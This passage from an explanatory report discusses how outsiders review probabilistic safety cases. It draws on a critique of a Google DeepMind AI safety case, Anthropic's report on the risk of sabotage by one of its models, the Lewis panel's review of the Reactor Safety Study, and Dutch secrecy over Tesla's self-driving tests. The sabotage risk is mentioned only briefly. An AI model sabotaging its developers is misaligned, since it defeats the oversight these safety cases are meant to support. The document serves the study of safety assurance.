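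Some of these objections would apply to almost any AI system. For example, the reviewers objected that testing alone cannot demonstrate a failure probability as low as one in a billion. They also judged the document by the standards for a release decision, though it may have been research. But several objections were to specific, fixable problems, such as the missing description of the deployment. Google DeepMind had already raised 10 of the 20 defeaters on the reviewers' list.

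Google DeepMind's safety case was a written argument with test results, not a probabilistic program, so the review shows what reviewers ask for but not whether a program would satisfy them. With a program, the writers would have had to decide which components to include, and the reviewers could have changed the assumptions about oversight. A program would not have settled what counts as severe harm, or whether a test about configuration files measures situational awareness.

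Developers have much more information than these reviewers did. Bowman (2025) reports in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models took six months and drew on hundreds of people. An outside team of six could not reconstruct that much information from a published paper.

### Reviewing the reactor study

Outsiders have challenged probabilistic risk models for longer in nuclear power than in any other field. The Reactor Safety Study, the first of its kind, estimated the risk of a major reactor accident from the failure rates of thousands of components. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that a government adviser wondered in 1972 whether they dared to attempt it. When the study came out, the NRC announced that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely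 to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

Congressman Morris Udall, chair of the House Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs, wrote to express misgivings about the study. The NRC then appointed a panel of seven, including past critics and defenders, under the physicist Harold Lewis. The panel approved of the method but not of how the study had applied it. It could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was certain that their error bounds were too narrow, and called them "greatly understated" in general. The study's team had examined two reactors in detail and applied the results to a hundred.

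The panel's most striking example concerns the chance that three neighbouring control rods all fail to shut a reactor down. One rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If failures are independent, all three fail with probability 10⁻¹². If all three fail on 1% of the occasions when one does, the probability is 10⁻⁶. The analysts took the geometric mean of the two:

√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

The ordinary average would have been 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times higher, and the analysts had no good reason to prefer either figure. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". They recommended giving upper and lower bounds when the data cannot support a single figure, and carrying that uncertainty through the rest of the calculation.

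Reviewers could check the study's figures for shutdown systems against operating experience. Engineers testing a reactor in Germany had found its shutdown system out of order, the only such failure in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, a fault goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the chance that the system is out of order when needed is about 1/659 × 2/52, or 6 in 100,000. This is four to five times the study's estimate.

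Much of the panel's criticism was that the study was hard to follow. The printed report was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and readers who wanted to check a calculation had to go from one appendix to another. The analysts had written down many of their assumptions, but outsiders still could not audit them.

In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable. It told its staff to include a copy of the panel's review whenever they sent out the study. But it supported wider use of the method, especially for comparing one accident sequence or design with another, where an error common to both matters less.

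The study's defenders did not accept all of this criticism. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study had most likely overestimated the average risk by a factor of 12 and that its error bars were 13 times too small. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in Nuclear Technology, cites an industry report that described the error bounds as "perhaps understated" but not necessarily greatly so. Even these sources were consistent with the panel's complaint that the study understated its uncertainty.

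Lewis and colleagues also criticised some of the reviewers. They wrote that in debates on reactor safety, a peer comment had come to mean anything that anybody wrote to anybody, and serious objections were lost among the rest. Part of the NRC's staff had responded with a "siege mentality" and kept defending the control-rod calculation long after they should have dropped it. A reversal analysis would help here, because the staff could start with the objections that might change a decision.

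Peer review has since become routine. In 1989, the NRC published a draft successor to the study and had outside experts review it. When a plant uses a risk model to support a licensing request, the agency now expects the model to have been peer-reviewed against an industry standard. Review does not settle every dispute about the inputs, though. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has objected that plants' risk models assume workers make far fewer mistakes than operating experience shows.

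### Secrecy and independence

Reviewers can do none of this if they cannot see the evidence. In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver's close attention. Kirkham and Mannes (2026) report in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* that RDW has since encouraged the rest of the EU to adopt the system, but will not disclose how it tested the system or why it judged it safe. RDW told them that the details were Tesla's commercial secrets. Tesla had been pressing RDW for confidentiality since late 2024, according to emails that Reuters obtained.

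RDW says it did not rely on Tesla's own statistics and carried out extensive tests on tracks and public roads. That may be true, but outsiders cannot get past the first steps of a review. For example, they cannot find out what RDW assumed about how often drivers look away, and changing that assumption could well reverse the verdict.

Some secrecy is legitimate, particularly for models of cyberattacks or biological weapons. The experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe favoured tiered disclosure, in which the public gets the general findings and trusted technical bodies get the details. They thought a model's structure was often more useful to share than its exact parameter values, which can be more sensitive. The robot company could publish its program and the 75% catch rate at which the verdict reverses, and show its recordings only to the regulator. RDW could publish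 what it measured and what counted as a pass, and give the test logs to other countries' authorities.

Barrett and colleagues add that developers should disclose when they are withholding evidence and explain its role in the argument. They also worry that criticism will discourage companies from publishing safety cases. Google DeepMind published its case and received a long list of faults, while RDW published almost nothing and gave reviewers little to criticise. When disclosure is voluntary, the more open organisation is therefore at a disadvantage, which is a reason for regulators to make disclosure mandatory. The workshop participants also suggested legal protection for developers who report a risk in good faith before they have fixed it.

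Payment is another obstacle, because a reviewer who depends on a developer for future work has a reason to be lenient. Jackson and colleagues say that an organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit it, and that auditors could be assigned to developers at random.

Reviewers can have conflicts of interest even when developers do not pay them. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis panel, took a senior research post at the NRC in August 1978, a month before the panel delivered its report to the agency. The report was still harsh, perhaps because the panel included people with opposing views. Another member, Frank von Hippel, wrote in a footnote that he doubted the method could ever show that the chance of a meltdown was far below what experience had already established.

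### Tuning and false precision

Analysts who know the limit can adjust a model until it passes, without inventing any data. The rain program gives 0.6 collisions a year, which is above the limit. Suppose one set of traffic counts finds a vehicle on 2% of crossings and another finds 1.8%, and that estimates of how often an uncaught miss ends in a collision range from 9% to 10%. Choosing the lower figure both times reduces the result to 0.49. Each choice is defensible on its own, and the analyst may not notice favouring the lower figures.

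This is easier to detect if the company states the limit, the data sources and the rules for choosing between sources before it runs the model, and keeps every version of the code with the reason for each change. A reviewer who finds that eleven versions failed and the twelfth passed can then check what changed in the twelfth. Jackson and colleagues note that limits fixed in advance probably call for simpler, more repeatable models than exploratory work does, so a company may need one model for the decision and another for research.

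Version records also help reviewers check whether the evidence is about the right system. If the company updates its perception software, the 1% miss rate in the program still describes the old version.

A single figure can also look more certain than it is. Suppose each of the four percentages in the first robot program could be too high or too low by up to a factor of two, at 95% confidence. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the result could be wrong by up to a factor of four at the same confidence. The expected number of collisions, estimated at 0.2, could then be between 0.05 and 0.8, with about a 10% chance of exceeding the limit, which a report that gave only the estimate would not show.

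Adding detail to a model may not help. Participants in the AI workshop warned that a finely detailed model can create a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor, because each new part needs its own estimate, which the data will not support well.

### Assumption registers

The workshop participants also proposed recording every assumption in a model, with the evidence for it and how confident the modellers are. An entry for the robots might read: "Operators fail to catch 10% of missed vehicles. This estimate comes from 50 drills on random crossings. Our confidence is high for drills but low for real misses. The limit is reached at 25%. We should check this again if the software, the operators' workload or the weather changes."

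With such a register, a reviewer can trace a number to its source in minutes instead of weeks. The company can also see which entries to check when something changes. For example, a new camera affects the software's miss rate and perhaps the operator's view, but not the traffic. The participants generally agreed that significant new evidence should trigger an update, in addition to any scheduled updates. For AI systems, that evidence could be the release of a much more capable model or the discovery of a new kind of attack.

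A register can list only the assumptions its authors know they made. The engineer who wrote the first robot program never decided that rain was irrelevant, so would not have listed that assumption. A reviewer with a separate list of hazards can add the missing line: "Operator and software fail independently. Source: none."
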